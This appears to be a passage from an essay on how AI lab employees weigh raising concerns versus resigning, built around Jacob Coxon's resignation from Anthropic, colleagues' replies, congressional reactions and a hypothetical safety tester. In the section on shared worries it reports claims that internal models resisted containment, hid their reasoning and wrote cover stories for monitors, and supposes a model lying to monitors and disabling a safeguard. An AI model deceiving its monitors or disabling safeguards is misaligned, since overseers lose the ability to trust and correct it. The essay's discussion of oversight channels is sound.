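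Coxon's complaint was about the industry's direction, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

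It isn't publicly clear whether Coxon first raised the concern with his managers. Telling them that AI might be catastrophic would have given them little new information. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". He could still have asked internally for something specific, such as a commitment not to automate certain research before outsiders had reviewed the plan, and an answer would have been informative.

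Leaving cost him money, which made his sincerity harder to question. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees there must stay six months before any equity vests. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether.

### How colleagues and the company responded

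Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

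The 10% figure is Hubinger's personal estimate, and nobody has a way to measure it. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, argues that many people at the labs are out of touch because their surroundings make extreme views seem normal. Its author still thinks Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of lab employees, though perhaps not a majority, hold similar views.

Five days after Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compares the two men's proposals. Coxon thought a fix might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei had just published an essay in favour of pacing AI, but he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. They agreed about the danger but not about what Anthropic should do. Amodei had also signed the July statement, so his reply doesn't show that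 the resignation changed his mind.

Hubinger and Marks were candid, but their chief executive broadly shared their view. Joan therefore can't tell from their posts how her lab would treat someone who publicly said it had tested a particular model for too few days.

Coxon's posts had 169 million views by September 13. According to paddo, Leike's resignation had reached about 6 million, and that of another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, about 1 million. Paddo credits the difference mainly to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon wrote. It probably also helped that the Wall Street Journal had an interview ready and that the summer's break-ins had already alarmed people. Gizmodo notes that Coxon acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe.

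### What followed in Congress

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

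Republican leaders, who control both chambers, showed no urgency about the matter, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill later in September, but it has not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

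Coxon got attention, but his effect on legislation is harder to judge. Sanders already favoured regulation, and Lieu already had a bill. Several Democrats said they would take up the issue in the next Congress if they won a majority, so the resignation may matter more then.

New York City's council also invited AI whistleblowers to a hearing on October 5, and Coxon planned to testify. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay after reported violations, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon had not alleged a violation, so this reward would not help someone who resigns for the same reasons.

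### When everyone already shares the worry

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills's sources said these models were hard or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

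Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, out of thousands who work at the two companies, so the article can't show what share of staff agree. It also doesn't establish whether the sources first tried an internal channel.

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people worry most, but both could be right. An executive may fear superintelligence in general and still not know that a model lied to its monitors last week, because the employees who saw it assumed someone else had reported it.

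Employees can still need a channel for raising a worry that everyone shares. If 500 employees think the next model is dangerous, and only three of them know that it disabled a safeguard, discussing the general worry over lunch won't get that finding to the people deciding what to do. A channel also obliges someone to answer. Without one, staff can agree for months that a model is unsafe while nobody in authority says whether the lab will keep training it, who decided and why.

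Keeping models internal would make this more important. Joan can attach her objection to a release because her lab must review the tests before approving one. If the lab uses a model every day for research but never releases it, she may have no launch meeting at which to object. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. A lab that believes this should let staff object formally before a training run, before internal use and before a launch. Outsiders would also see even less of internal models, so the lab would depend more on its own staff to notice problems.

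### The case for staying

An employee who resigns gives up the access and influence they might have stayed quiet to protect, and their knowledge of the lab will be out of date within months.

Her departure could also make the lab less careful. Hirschman's book grew partly out of the question of why Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. Suppose Joan's team has ten testers, three of whom would refuse to sign off a weak test. If those three resign in protest and the lab replaces them with people who would sign, nobody left on the team would refuse.

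Hubinger stays out of a similar hope, that an imperfect company trying its best will do better with worried people in it. That hope can justify staying every time, just as the prospect of a bigger dispute can always justify keeping quiet, so someone who stays for influence should be able to name a decision she has influenced. If Joan can't think of one after a year, her presence may reassure her colleagues more than it makes the models safer.

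### The case for leaving

A person who leaves can criticise the company without worrying about her next project, though confidentiality duties still limit what she can reveal. Giving up money to leave also helps persuade people that she is sincere. And she stops contributing to work she thinks is wrong, which may matter to her even if the company quickly replaces her.

How much Joan's absence would matter depends on her job. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so by his own reasoning his leaving removed a little of what was causing the danger. Joan tests models for danger, so her resignation would slow the lab only if it couldn't release models without her, and a less careful person might run the next test. Other things being equal, the case for leaving is therefore stronger for a pretraining researcher than for a safety tester.

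It is stronger still when the concern is about the company's direction. Joan can win an argument about six days of testing without changing anything else about the company. The engineer would need his employer to give up its main business, and he is unlikely to achieve that through internal discussion. If the people in charge have heard his case and clearly refused, he will probably learn little from asking again.

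Some employees explain their resignations to colleagues but not to the public. When Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in 2025, he reportedly wrote in an internal message that he was frustrated by the company's growing reluctance to publish research critical of AI. A lab could learn more from such departures by having someone outside the chain of command ask every departing safety researcher what they had tried to change and what answer they got. That person could pass the replies to the board while the models the researcher worried about are still in testing.
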